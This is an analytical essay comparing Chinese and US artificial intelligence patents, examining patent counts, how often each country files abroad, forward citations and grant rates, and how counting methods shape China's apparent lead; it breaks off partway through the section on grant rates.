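# Chinese AI patents compared with US ones: foreign filing, citations and renewal

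## What AI patent counts measure, and how large China's lead is

China's patent office now grants several times as many artificial intelligence (AI) patents each year as the US office does. Governments, economists and journalists use such counts to compare the two countries as inventors. But a count gives trivial and important inventions the same weight, so many researchers have studied whether the average Chinese AI patent is worth as much as the average American one. The answer depends partly on what a patent is and on what the published totals include, which varies more than one would expect from the headlines.

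### From application to granted patent

A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited period, typically 20 years from the filing date. In return, the inventor publicly describes the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to understand it and build on it.

*Patents and Artificial Intelligence* (Thomas and Murdick, 2020), a primer for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how an application becomes a patent. The application explains the invention and ends with a set of claims, which define exactly what the applicant wants to control. Most patent offices keep the application secret for 18 months and then publish it. An examiner decides whether the invention is new, useful and not obvious to an ordinary practitioner, usually after a long negotiation over the claims. If the examiner accepts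 a version of the claims, the office grants the patent, and only then can the owner enforce it. One invention can therefore produce both a published application and a granted patent, but only the granted patent shows that an examiner approved it.

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines every application unless the applicant withdraws it, and in 2020 this took just under two years on average. The China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA) examines an application only if the applicant requests it, which they have three years to do, so a Chinese grant could come in less than two years or more than four. Most patents granted in a given year are for inventions from some years earlier.

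AI inventions can be hard to patent. US law treats mathematical relationships and algorithms as abstract ideas, which nobody can patent. Since the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* ruling, running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to make it patentable. The applicant has to show something more, such as a practical application that makes a machine work better. Other countries have their own rules, so an AI invention that qualifies at one patent office may fail at another.

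A patent also protects an invention only where it was granted, so a company that wants protection in both the US and China has to file in both. The Patent Cooperation Treaty (PCT) makes this easier. A single PCT application gives the applicant 30 months to decide in which countries to proceed, though it never becomes a patent itself. Because one invention can lead to applications and patents in several countries, analysts group all those that protect the same invention into a patent family. Counting families comes closer to counting inventions than counting individual documents does.

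Utility models, the weaker of China's two kinds of protection for inventions, account for little of its lead in AI patents. The stronger kind, the invention patent, is the counterpart of the ordinary US patent (the "utility patent"), with a full examination and a 20-year life. A utility model is cheaper, lasts 10 years and gets a lighter examination. It can protect only things with a physical shape and structure, which rules out software and methods. Thomas and Murdick found that utility models made up only about 3 percent of Chinese AI patents, so excluding them would barely reduce China's lead. There is more reason to suspect that they inflate Chinese patent statistics across all technologies, since in 2019 CNIPA received almost two million utility model applications, against 1.4 million for invention patents.

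### The size of the lead

The most widely quoted series comes from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, up from 3,866 in 2010. China accounts for 74.2 percent of the 2024 total and the United States for 12.1 percent. The report's charts show about 97,990 Chinese patents and 15,920 US ones, a ratio of about six to one. (The report's text gives the US figure as 15,290, apparently by mistake, since only 15,920 matches the percentage.) The US share peaked at 42.8 percent in 2015, when China's was under 20 percent. Population explains only part of the current gap, since China has about 7.0 AI grants per 100,000 inhabitants and the United States 4.7. South Korea has 14.3.

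A second series, from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the PCT, counts published patent families in generative AI only. Generative AI systems produce content such as text, images and code. WIPO found 38,210 families from China and 6,276 from the United States for 2014 to 2023, according to UN News' *China-based inventors lead on global GenAI patents*. The ratio is again about six to one, although this series covers a narrower field and uses a different kind of count.

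WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts more than 43,000 Chinese families in 2024 and 2025, more than in the whole preceding decade. WIPO links the surge to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, whose effects took time to show because applications stay secret for 18 months. US output grew faster, though from a much lower base. It rose from about 1,185 families in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025, or 92 percent a year, compared with 64 percent for China. The ratio of Chinese to US families therefore fell by roughly a quarter in two years.

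National totals can depend heavily on one company's filing policy. Japan's count of generative AI patent families rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, and nearly 3,000 of the new ones belong to the technology investor SoftBank, which filed virtually all of them in 2023. China's lead does not depend on one company. Its largest owner of generative AI patents, Tencent, holds 2,702 families, about 3 percent of the Chinese total since 2014.

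### Why the totals differ

Totals for AI patents differ between datasets, sometimes by a factor of several, partly because of which documents each dataset counts. CSET's 2020 database contained 230,855 published applications and 56,677 granted patents, which together formed 155,770 families, so any of these three numbers could be given as its total. The choice of document also explains much of the difference between the AI Index's 131,121 grants in 2024 and the more than 435,000 AI families that WIPO counts for 2025. WIPO's figure includes applications that no examiner has yet accepted, some of which will never be granted.

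Which country leads also depends on the period counted. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) identifies 876,668 AI patents granted by the USPTO between 1976 and 2023, and 651,630 granted by CNIPA between 2010 and 2023. The US total is larger because its series starts 34 years earlier. China leads in annual grants, with 183,302 in 2023 against 48,197 in the United States.

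Patent counts also depend on how AI patents are defined. Neither the Chinese nor the US patent office has an official category for them, and researchers have tried several substitutes. Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data*, compared four methods on the same US patents from 1990 to 2019. A keyword search found 67,187 AI patents. WIPO's method, which combines keywords with the codes that patent offices use to mark a patent's technical field, found 158,652. A search for patents that cite AI research found 178,004, and a machine-learning classifier built at the USPTO found 595,047. Only 1.36 percent of the patents found by at least one method were found by all four. In the later years, growth slowed in two of the sets and sped up in the other two.

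The AI Index uses a keyword method. Stanford HAI machine-translated foreign-language titles and abstracts, searched all titles and abstracts for AI terms, and added patents with AI-related codes. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* uses a similar mix of keywords and codes. Fang and colleagues instead trained a language model on patents that people had labeled by hand. They report that 97 percent of the patents it flags as AI are AI patents, and that it finds 91 percent of the AI patents in the test set. They report 40.5 and 37.5 percent, respectively, for the USPTO's older classifier.

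Those scores come from US patents. Fang and colleagues checked the Chinese ones more indirectly, by showing that the patents their model selected cite US AI patents more, and share more of their vocabulary, than other Chinese patents do. This is good evidence that the model finds AI in Chinese texts, but it does not supply an error rate. An error that affects both countries' counts in the same proportion would not change the ratio between them, but a method that defines AI more broadly in one country than in the other would. Something like that may explain the difference between the two series of grants. Fang and colleagues' Chinese figure for 2023 is nearly twice the AI Index's for 2024, but their US figure is three times as high, so China's lead is just under four to one in their data, compared with six to one in the AI Index. Part of the difference is probably due to how inventions patented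 in both countries are counted. The AI Index counts each invention once, under a single country, whereas a count of everything that each office grants includes the same invention on both sides if both offices have granted it.

The remaining difficulty is deciding a patent's nationality. Thomas and Murdick give the example of IBM patenting something invented at its laboratory in China, and see no clear answer to whether the patent is American or Chinese. WIPO goes by where the inventors live, which counts some families under more than one country. CSET's tracker, which Our World in Data (2026) republishes, goes by the office where the first application in the family was filed. The AI Index goes by the office that first granted a patent in the family. This probably favors the United States a little, if anything, because roughly half of the applications at the USPTO come from abroad, against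 about a tenth at CNIPA, so a larger share of the "US" patents is likely to be foreign inventions.

Ownership sounds like the most natural test, but it has a problem of its own, which is that large companies hold patents through subsidiaries in convenient places. Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*, took the AI Index's patents for 2010 to 2023 and reassigned them, first by the country of the applicant and then by the country of its parent company. The applicant's country gave China 220,463 patents and the United States 80,371. With the parent company's country, both fell slightly, to 207,678 and 76,676, while the Cayman Islands rose from 1,753 to 11,862. Nobody supposes that the Cayman Islands are an AI power. Thomas and Murdick mention that Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, files some of its patents through an entity there, so a part of those 11,862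 are presumably Chinese in every sense but the legal one. China's lead comes out at 2.7 to one on both versions. It is smaller than in the 2024 figures chiefly because the period reaches back to years when the United States held a much larger share. (About 17 percent of the patents had no information on the applicant, which leaves some room for error.)

CSET tested its rule on 7,335 machine learning applications published in 2019. The country of first filing, which the rule uses to assign nationality, matched the owner's country in 85 percent of cases and the first inventor's in 81 percent. The owner's and first inventor's countries matched each other in only 81.5 percent, so going by first filing is about as good as the alternatives. In the extreme case where 15 percent of China's grants in the AI Index for 2024 really belonged to US owners, China's lead would drop from six to one to 2.7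 to one. The errors are very unlikely to all run in one direction, and even then China would be well ahead. The annual counts put its recent lead at between four and six to one, and no reasonable definition of an AI patent or rule for assigning nationality eliminates it.

### What the counts leave out

Patent counts include only the inventions that someone chose to patent. OpenAI released 19 notable AI models in 2025, more than any other organization, according to Stanford HAI, which uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Yet WIPO found that as of late 2025 OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 1,083 patent families in generative AI alone, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest financial backers, had 2,985. OpenAI's patents cover product features, such as code generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of its models. WIPO infers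 that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving fast, which makes sense because a patent would require it to publish how the invention works.

If US developers keep more of their best work secret than Chinese developers do, the counts overstate China's lead. One company's example is not enough to show that they do, and Microsoft, IBM and Alphabet all patent heavily. Researchers test the quality of patents in three main ways: whether the applicant also files abroad, how often later patents cite the patent, and whether it passes examination and its owner keeps paying the renewal fees that hold it in force.

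## How often Chinese AI patents are filed abroad

Analysts read foreign filing as a sign of value partly because it means paying more for translation, lawyers and fees, which few companies do for an invention they expect to earn nothing from. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* gives two more reasons. To get a patent in another country, the applicant has to convince an examiner there, who applies different legal standards and searches different databases of earlier inventions. China's patent subsidies also mainly encouraged domestic filings, so they are a less likely motive for filing abroad. For similar reasons, analysts have sometimes given extra weight to "triadic" patents, those filed for the same invention in the United States, Europe and Japan.

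Foreign filing is an imperfect sign, because a foreign application has yet to pass its second examination and a PCT application may never lead to one. By 2025 the USPTO had also identified more than 3,900 applications with falsified signatures or related irregularities, although China IPR describes these as a small fraction of the filings that originate in China.

### Why recent patents look domestic

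An applicant can file in other countries up to 12 months after the first filing and still keep the original date, which is used to decide whose invention came first. The PCT's 30-month limit also runs from the first filing.

A company that files in Beijing in January 2023 and takes the PCT route can wait until July 2025 to apply for a US patent. CNIPA publishes the Chinese application around July 2024, while the US application takes some months after filing to appear in databases. If the company waits, a search at the end of 2024 will find the Chinese and PCT applications but nothing at any foreign national office.

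Chinese applicants use the slower PCT route for more than half of their foreign applications. CNIPA's *6-1 Patent Applications for Invention Overseas Originated from the Mainland of China* lists 110,883 applications abroad in 2021 across all technologies, of which 61,102 (55 percent) came through the PCT.

Because of the delay, every country's figures understate how many of its recent patents will eventually be filed abroad. The effect is largest for China, because so many of its AI patents are recent. In the database that Thomas and Murdick used, which ends in March 2020, three-quarters of the Chinese AI patent families dated from 2017 or later.

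### The 4 percent figure

The best-known figures on foreign filing come from WIPO (2019), which studied 339,828 AI patent families in data extracted in March 2018. First filings in China overtook those in the United States in 2014 and reached about 33,000 in 2016. Only 4 percent of the inventions first filed in China were later filed at another office, compared with 32 percent of those first filed in the United States and 40 percent of those first filed in Japan. Excluding China, the rates ranged from 25 to 63 percent. WIPO counts a PCT application as a second filing, so all these rates include some inventions that never reached a foreign national office.

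The US rate is probably higher than 32 percent. WIPO's chapter on geography reports that 31.5 percent of US first filings led to a PCT application, but some US applicants skip the PCT and file directly at a foreign office. The chapter's figures allow a rough estimate of the share filed abroad by either route. Canadian applicants made 2,779 first filings at the USPTO, apparently 2.7 percent of all first filings there, which implies a total of about 103,000. About 59,000 of those (26 percent of the 227,627 families filed at only one office) seem to have gone no further, which leaves about 43 percent that were filed abroad. This estimate relies on rounded percentages and on my reading of an ambiguous sentence in the study, so 32 percent is still the figure to quote, but as a likely minimum.

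The recency of China's patents could explain only a small part of its low 4 percent foreign filing rate. Even if half of the Chinese families were too recent to have been filed abroad, leaving them out would raise the rate to 8 percent, still less than a third of the lowest rate elsewhere.

These rates are easy to confuse with those for all technologies. Thomas and Murdick quote figures showing that, across all fields, Chinese applicants filed 4 percent of their 2016 applications overseas, while US applicants filed over 40 percent. The Chinese rate is the same as the one for AI, but it covers every technology and only one year.

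More recent figures for all technologies show that Chinese applicants file more patent applications in the United States than US applicants file in China, but at a lower rate relative to their home filings. According to China IPR, Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention patent applications in the United States in 2023, about 3 percent of the number they filed at home. US applicants filed 40,380 in China, or about 13 percent of the roughly 300,000 they file at home each year, based on Thomas and Murdick's figures for 2019. On this narrower comparison, which counts only filings in each other's country, the US rate is about four times the Chinese rate.

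### Growth since 2017

Thomas and Murdick counted foreign applications rather than inventions, so an invention filed in five foreign countries appears five times. In their database, AI inventions first filed in China had led to 2,894 PCT applications, against 13,487 for inventions first filed in the United States. The gap was wider at other countries' offices, with 5,237 applications from Chinese first filings and 34,713 from US ones. Counting applications favors the United States, since WIPO found that US applicants extend their AI patents to a wide range of markets, while the few Chinese applicants who file abroad mostly choose the United States or the PCT.

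The United States led China in AI patent applications filed in other countries by more than 16 to one before 2017, and by about four to one from 2017 to early 2020. Over 80 percent of the Chinese applications had appeared since 2017, compared with half of the US ones. Many of the Chinese PCT applications were also still within the 30 months allowed for filing national applications, so more of these may have followed.

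The same change is visible across all technologies. Foreign filings by Chinese applicants more than doubled between 2013 and 2018, from 29,000 to 66,000, while those by US applicants rose from 213,000 to 230,000. In 2019 China passed the United States in PCT applications for the first time. Many Chinese applications do seem to survive examination abroad: CNIPA's *6-2 Patent Grants for Invention Overseas Originated from the Mainland of China* lists 53,770 foreign grants in 2021. Most of those must stem from applications made a few years earlier, when the annual number was not much higher than that. (The figures come from different series, so they do not give an exact success rate.)

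WIPO's 2026 update counts international generative AI patent families, meaning those published in two or more jurisdictions. Their number rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, when they made up about 9 percent of all generative AI families. WIPO says the share is low because Chinese applicants, who usually file at home, account for most of the total, and because many of the patents are so new that their owners may still extend them abroad.

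The international share was about 14 percent in 2023 and fell by a third over the next two years. A fall is expected, because families published in 2025 have had two fewer years to be filed in other countries than those published in 2023. China's weight in the world total helps to explain why the share was already low in 2023, but it cannot explain the fall, because Chinese families grew at about the same rate as the total, 64 percent a year.

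WIPO does not break down international families by country, but its totals give an upper limit for China's rate. China accounted for roughly three-quarters of the generative AI families published in 2024 and 2025, which suggests about 28,000 in 2025. If all 3,297 international families were Chinese, China's rate would be about 12 percent. The true rate must be well below that, since US, Japanese, Korean and European companies own many of these families.

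### What foreign filing does to China's lead

WIPO counted 38,210 Chinese generative AI patent families and 6,276 US ones for 2014 to 2023, a Chinese lead of about six to one. If 4 percent of the Chinese families and 32 percent of the US ones were filed abroad, China would have about 1,530 foreign-filed inventions and the United States about 2,010, a US lead of about 1.3 to one. This is only an illustration, because it applies rates for all AI patents up to early 2018 to a later and narrower set.

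China has more foreign-filed AI inventions than the United States only if its lead in total AI patents is larger than the US foreign-filing rate divided by the Chinese one. At rates of 32 percent for the United States and 4 percent for China, China would need more than eight times as many patents. In recent years it has been granted only four to six times as many per year.

But this result depends on the filing rate used. In August 2024 Al Jazeera's *China wrestles with ‘quantity over quality’ in generative AI patents* reported an estimate that China had filed 2,926 of its generative AI patents overseas. That is 7.7 percent of 38,210, and it would put China ahead of the United States by almost 1.5 to one. Alex He, a senior fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, made the estimate by applying China's usual rate of overseas filing. Because he did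 not count the patents, the estimate cannot settle whether 4 or 7.7 percent is closer to the truth.

| Chinese rate | US rate | Chinese foreign-filed families | US foreign-filed families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32% | about 1,530 | about 2,010 |
| 7.7% | 32% | about 2,930 | about 2,010 |
| 7.7% | 43% | about 2,930 | about 2,700 |

With the US rate at 32 percent, China would match the US in foreign-filed inventions at a rate of 5.3 percent. If the US rate is about 43 percent, China would need 7.1 percent. Nobody has measured the Chinese rate for generative AI well enough to say whether it is above or below these thresholds. Either country could be ahead, but they seem to be much closer in foreign-filed inventions than in raw counts.

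### Home markets and weak inventions

It is tempting to conclude that Chinese applicants stay at home because their inventions would not survive abroad. The obvious reply is that a company has little use for a patent in a country where it does no business. Al Jazeera reports Alex He's view that Tencent, Baidu and the insurer Ping An, among others, focus mainly on the Chinese market, and that the companies filing abroad, such as Huawei, ZTE and Vivo, already have a presence there. Many of the generative AI patents also cover tools for internal use. An insurer that uses AI to run its own operations in China gains little from a patent in Germany, however good the tool is. (ByteDance, which He also lists as domestic, fits less well, since its app TikTok has a huge audience outside China.)

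Some large applicants outside China also file almost all their AI patents at home. WIPO found that two of the world's 20 largest AI patent applicants, China's state-owned electricity company State Grid and the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, filed more than 98 percent of their AI patents at home. In Japan as a whole, 40 percent of AI inventions are also filed abroad. The US Navy files almost exclusively at home too. Bosch, Canon, Samsung, Siemens, Sony and Toyota, which all sell worldwide, filed more than half of their AI inventions at more than one office. Chinese companies with foreign customers can also file widely abroad. Huawei and ZTE filed more international (PCT) applications than any other company in 2016, across all technologies, according to Barker Brettell's *Has ‘fake news’ infiltrated IP statistics?*.

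Universities also lower China's foreign filing rate. Of the 500 largest AI patent applicants in WIPO's study, 110 were Chinese universities or public research organizations, against 20 American ones, and the leading Chinese ones filed almost nothing abroad. By contrast, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, the CEA, which is also a research organization, filed more than 90 percent of its AI inventions at more than one office. China IPR points out that Chinese universities may patent to help with academic promotion, research funding or rankings. A domestic patent can serve those purposes even if the invention has no commercial value, so a low foreign filing rate is a stronger reason to doubt the value of the universities' patents than of State Grid's.

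The home-market explanation has two weaknesses. First, the United States also has a very large home market, yet its applicants file abroad at at least eight times the Chinese rate. Second, the famous Chinese companies own only a small part of the patents. The 15 Chinese organizations among WIPO's 25 largest owners of generative AI patents hold about 15,500 families, roughly a fifth of the Chinese total since 2014. The rest belong to smaller owners, and Ping An's insurance business in China doesn't explain why they don't file abroad. Some surely have good inventions but no foreign customers, while others have inventions that are not worth the fees.

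An owner who pays for patent protection in several countries probably expects the invention to earn money there. An owner who files only in China may have a poor invention, or may just sell mainly in China. A fairer test would compare the AI patents of Chinese and US companies that depend equally on foreign sales. If the Chinese companies still filed abroad much less often, reliance on the home market could not explain the difference.

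## How often Chinese and US AI patents are cited

The average US AI patent receives considerably more forward citations, which are citations from later patents, than the average Chinese one, though the size of the lead depends heavily on which citations one counts. Patents cite earlier documents that bear on whether their inventions are new, so a patent that many later ones cite has probably mattered to the technology around it. These citations usually come from someone other than the patent's owner, whereas the owner alone decides whether to file abroad.

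### Who adds the citations

Both applicants and examiners add citations, and the balance between them differs by country. US applicants must tell the USPTO about every document they know of that affects whether the invention is patentable. If an applicant deliberately hides one, a court can make the patent unenforceable, so US applicants tend to list too many. Chinese law also asks applicants for reference material, but without a comparable penalty, so examiners add most of the citations on Chinese patents. Examiners need only the few documents that decide the case, so Chinese reference lists are much shorter than US ones.

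US and Chinese AI patents mostly cite patents from their own country. Santarlasci and colleagues counted citations among AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 in the five main regions (the United States, China, Japan, the European Union and South Korea). They found that 80 percent of the citations made by US patents went to other US patents, and 73 percent of those made by Chinese patents went to other Chinese patents. Different specialties can't explain much of this home bias, because the technical fields of US and Chinese AI patents overlap by 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical portfolios. Language, shared markets and familiar institutions are likelier reasons. Because of home bias, US patents get most of their citations from other US patents, which have the longest citation lists.

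The United States also has an advantage in citation counts because its AI patents tend to be older and have had more time to be cited. Fang and colleagues found that 28 percent of the AI patents CNIPA granted between 2010 and 2023 date from 2023, compared with 7 percent at the USPTO.

The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) corrects for these distortions in *Highly cited patents granted in artificial intelligence, machine learning, autonomy* (2026), an index that adjusts for patent age, technical field and the length of the citing patents' reference lists. NCSES also waits at least three years before it calls a patent highly cited. Most widely quoted figures lack such corrections.

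### The AI Index figures

Stanford HAI reports that US patents received 51.9 percent of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 29.8 percent. It compares the US figure with the country's 12.1 percent share of patents, but that share covers only grants in 2024, and the US share was far larger in some earlier years. Santarlasci and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2023, US applicants held about 19 percent of AI patents and received 47 percent of the citations, while Chinese applicants held 53 percent and received 27 percent.

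US AI patents average 14.3 citations each (1,147,971 citations to 80,371 patents) and Chinese ones 3.0 (651,202 to 220,463), a ratio of 4.8 to one. A small number of very highly cited patents raise the US average. The most cited US patent family has 2,098 citations, and the most cited Chinese one has 272. The median AI patent family worldwide has two.

Adding the 2024 patent grants counted by the AI Index, and using its newer citation shares, raises the US lead in citations per patent to nearly six to one. This figure is rough because the two sources assign nationality differently. Each country's share of citations hardly changed. The lead grew mainly because the extra year added about 98,000 Chinese patents that were too new to have been cited much, which shows how much patent age matters.

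The US lead of 4.8 to one might fall to less than two to one if adjusted for patent age and citation rules. Going by the age profile in Fang and colleagues' data, leaving out the patents granted in 2023 would cut the lead to less than four to one if those patents had no citations. The length of reference lists could have a larger effect. For every AI patent they hold, US applicants made about 11.8 citations to AI patents from the five regions, and Chinese applicants made 3.7. Scaling the US citations down to the Chinese rate would cut the lead to about 2.3 to one. This estimate is crude, since some of the citations come from patents outside AI, but it suggests that differences in citing habits could account for half of the gap or more.

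The United States probably keeps some lead in citations after careful correction. NCSES's *Executive Summary* lists highly cited patents among the country's comparative advantages, although this finding covers all technologies, not just AI.

### Patents that nobody cites

A few highly cited patents can raise a country's average, so the share of patents with no citations is also useful. Stanford HAI estimates that 19 percent of US AI patents are still uncited after ten years, compared with 44 percent of Chinese, 42 percent of South Korean, 35 percent of European and 32 percent of Japanese ones.

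These figures come from survival curves, which allow for the many new patents by counting each patent only for as long as it has been observed. Suppose 20 out of 100 patents receive their first citation within a year, leaving 80 percent uncited. If 30 of the remaining 80 are too new to have had a second year, the calculation for that year uses only the other 50. If 10 of those 50 receive their first citation in the second year, the uncited share falls by a fifth, from 80 to 64 percent.

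Age therefore distorts the uncited rates much less than the averages. It still has some effect, because only the oldest patents show what happens in later years, and few of those are Chinese. The method assumes that newer patents will follow the same pattern. US patents also have longer reference lists, which makes it easier for a US patent to get its first citation.

The estimates also differ between studies. Santarlasci and colleagues, whose data end a year earlier and who assign patents by the applicant's country, estimate that about 15 percent of US patents, 37 percent of Chinese patents and 40 percent of South Korean patents are uncited. South Korea's share is close to China's in both sets of estimates, so a high uncited rate is not unique to the Chinese patent system.

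### The claim of seven to one

*Quality vs. quantity* (Buntz, 2024), an article in the trade magazine *R&D World*, reported a larger gap, with an average of 13.18 citations per US AI patent and 1.90 per Chinese one, a ratio of almost seven to one. The figures cover roughly the first ten months of 2024 and come from a dataset of more than 930 organizations, with 8,609 US and 12,945 Chinese patents.

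The article mentions no adjustment for age and does not explain how it counted citations. Patents granted in 2024 had been citable as granted patents for at most ten months, so many of the 13 citations presumably refer to the earlier published applications or to other members of the same families. The sample also contains about half as many US patents as the AI Index counts for the whole of 2024, but only about an eighth as many Chinese ones. The organizations it leaves out are mostly Chinese, and there is no evidence that those it includes are typical. The AI Index data are a much better basis for a ratio.

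### Citations from other countries

Counting only citations from third countries removes both US and Chinese home bias. In Santarlasci and colleagues' data, patents from Japan, the European Union and South Korea cited US AI patents 144,751 times and Chinese ones 17,221 times. Per patent, the US ones were cited more than 20 times as often.

| Citations counted, for AI patents granted 2010–2023 | Per US patent | Per Chinese patent | US lead |
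|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 14.3 | 3.0 | 4.8 to one |
| From the five main regions | 13.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 to one |
| The same, with US citations scaled to the Chinese rate | 6.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 to one |
| From Japan, the EU and South Korea only | 1.8 | 0.08 | 23 to one |

Patent age cannot explain a gap of that size, but visibility might explain a good part of it. Engineers and examiners outside China can more easily find and read about an invention if it has an English-language patent, and most Chinese AI inventions have only a Chinese one. Foreign citation counts therefore partly reflect how rarely Chinese applicants file abroad.

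*AI Supremacy*, a University of Gothenburg study of 915,891 AI patents from 2000 to 2023, finds the same pattern with a different method. It uses ordinary least squares regression to estimate how citations vary with the owner's country and type, such as university or company. Interaction terms allow the difference between owner types to vary by country. US corporations are the baseline.

Chinese universities do not differ detectably from US corporations, the baseline, in total citations (the coefficient is 0.01 and not statistically significant). Their coefficient for foreign citations is −0.59, reported in the study as 45 percent fewer citations than the baseline. For Chinese companies it is −0.29, or 25 percent fewer. These percentages are consistent with a regression on the logarithm of citations, since e to the power of −0.59 is about 0.55. Using a logarithm would also give less weight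 to the most heavily cited patents, which may be one reason the gap is so much smaller here than in the simple averages.

The study concludes that China has "citation inflation". Age is unlikely to explain why the universities' result changes when only foreign citations are counted, because the patents are the same age in both counts. But "inflation" suggests that the domestic citations are undeserved, which the regression can't show. Chinese researchers may know one another's work better than foreigners do.

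The study also finds that South Korean patents receive 27 percent more foreign citations than US patents, and European patents 35 percent more. This is probably weak evidence of higher quality. A citation from the United States counts as foreign for a Korean patent but not for an American one, so the foreign count excludes the largest source of citations to US patents. The comparison between the United States and China is fairer because the count excludes citations from a large home market for both.

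Data from Fang and colleagues suggest that Chinese universities' domestic citations come disproportionately from universities and research institutes. The researchers calculate how often each type of owner cites each type, relative to how many patents the cited type has, and scale each citing type's scores to add up to 1. With three types of owner in China, even citing would make every score a third. Universities and research institutes score 0.60 for citing their own group's AI patents and 0.17 for citing those of private companies. Private companies score 0.47 for citing private companies, 0.32 for state-owned ones and 0.21 for universities and institutes.

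Fang and colleagues conclude from these scores that private companies build more on the state sector than on each other, because the two state-sector scores, 0.32 and 0.21, add up to 0.53. But that sum covers two of the three groups, so it would have been 0.67 if private companies cited all three equally. Per patent, they cite universities and institutes less than half as often as they cite one another. In the United States, where there are only two groups, companies' score for research institutions is 0.475, close to the 0.5 that equal citing would give. Chinese academic patents thus seem to get many of their citations from other academic patents. Private companies do still cite them, though, which they would have little reason to do if the patents were worthless.

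### Which country draws on the other

Citations also show whose work inventors use. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors rely more on US technology than the reverse. Their measure for China is

(citations to US patents ÷ US patents available) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ Chinese patents available)

and they calculate the mirror image for the United States. If Chinese patents cite US ones 100 times and Chinese ones 300 times, and there are three times as many Chinese patents to cite, the result is 1, which means no preference. Dividing by the number of available patents prevents China's growth in patenting from looking like a change in whose work people use.

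This measure of citation between the two countries has risen in both directions since about 2005, so they do not seem to be separating in AI. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), who devised the approach, found that links across all technologies had weakened in recent years. Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other US patents do. This imbalance is largest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

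Fang and colleagues refer to Chinese and US inventors, but they define the two groups by the office that granted the patent. Five of the ten largest owners in their US group are Japanese or South Korean (Canon, Samsung, Sony, Fujitsu and Toshiba). Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of "Chinese" patents in natural language processing. When Microsoft patents an invention in China and cites its own US patents, this counts as Chinese reliance on US technology. Only about a tenth of applications at CNIPA come from abroad, so patents owned by foreign companies are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but they could make it look stronger in fields such as language processing.

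Santarlasci and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping patents by the applicant's country, and their figures show a similar pattern. Chinese patents cited US AI patents 137,950 times, and US patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. Applying Fang and colleagues' formula to these totals gives about 0.64 for China and 0.013 for the United States. The US figure is low partly because many of the Chinese patents are new.

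In the text of the AI Index, Stanford HAI reports the opposite: US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite US patents far less often. The Index shows raw flows of citations, whereas Fang and colleagues adjust for the number of patents, which could explain why those two disagree. It would not explain the disagreement with Santarlasci and colleagues, who also count raw flows. They used an earlier version of the Index's dataset, but one more year of data could hardly reverse a ratio of five to one. Three of the four researchers on that paper list Stanford HAI as an affiliation.

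The sentence in the Index is probably a mistake, so the evidence does not really conflict. Most likely, someone read the Index's flow chart backwards. The chart has the citing countries on the left and the cited ones on the right, and reading it from right to left produces exactly the sentence in the text. The totals in Santarlasci and colleagues' paper confirm that left to right is correct. If their table were reversed, Chinese patents would have received at least 810,000 citations from the five regions, but the paper gives 651,202 from the whole world.

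### Whether citations measure value

Citations may also be a poor guide to patent quality. Higham, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2021) compared common indicators of quality, including citations, renewals and stock market reactions. According to Santarlasci and colleagues, they found that the indicators generally give inconsistent results about which patents are good, and that no single one is best because quality has several dimensions.

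This is a strong reason not to judge an individual patent by its citations, but a weaker objection to comparing hundreds of thousands of patents, because random errors largely cancel out in an average. However, age, reference lists and language all bias the comparison toward the United States, and averaging does not remove that bias. Correcting for it could greatly reduce the US lead in total citations. The US lead in foreign citations is too large for age or reference lists to explain, but foreign citations measure influence outside China, which is only one part of a patent's value.

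Fang and colleagues also estimated the value of patents without using citations. They used a method from Kogan and colleagues (2017), which estimates a patent's value from unusual movement in the owner's share price around the grant date. In both countries, investors valued listed companies' AI patents more highly than their other patents, in every AI field. The average Chinese patent was worth less than the average US one, but Fang and colleagues attributed this to the difference in size between the two stock markets, so it does not show which country's inventions are better.

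They argue that the premium is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies patent AI purely to collect subsidies. The premium is evidence against that idea, but it isn't decisive, because shareholders also value a patent that brings in a subsidy. The method also works only for companies with a share price, so it cannot value the patents of universities or unlisted companies.

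## Grant rates, renewal and the effect of subsidies

In 2020 nobody could yet tell how many of China's AI patent applications would become patents. Thomas and Murdick found that China had more AI patent families than any other country, but that a much smaller percentage of them contained a granted patent than in the United States. The portfolios of Ping An, Baidu, Tencent, State Grid and the leading Chinese universities consisted almost entirely of applications. Examiners may have been rejecting these applications, or may not have reached them yet, since most of the Chinese families were only a few years old. Thomas and Murdick expected this to become clear over the next few years, as the applications either succeeded or lapsed.

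### What became of the applications

Skeptics often relied on a grant rate for all technologies. Thomas and Murdick quote figures showing that in 2017 CNIPA granted 26 percent of applications from domestic applicants and 68 percent of those from foreign ones. In 2019 it examined 1.02 million applications and granted 453,000, or about 45 percent.

The 26 percent figure is probably misleading. Few applications filed in 2017 could have been granted that same year, so the figure is most likely the number of grants in 2017 divided by the number of new applications. That ratio understates the success rate of any group whose applications are growing fast. *The Anatomy of Chinese Innovation* (Boeing, Brandt and colleagues, 2024) covers all applications for Chinese invention patents from 1985 to 2019. Domestic applications grew by about 27 percent a year, and overseas applications grew by about 3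 percent a year in the 2010s. A grant took around three years.

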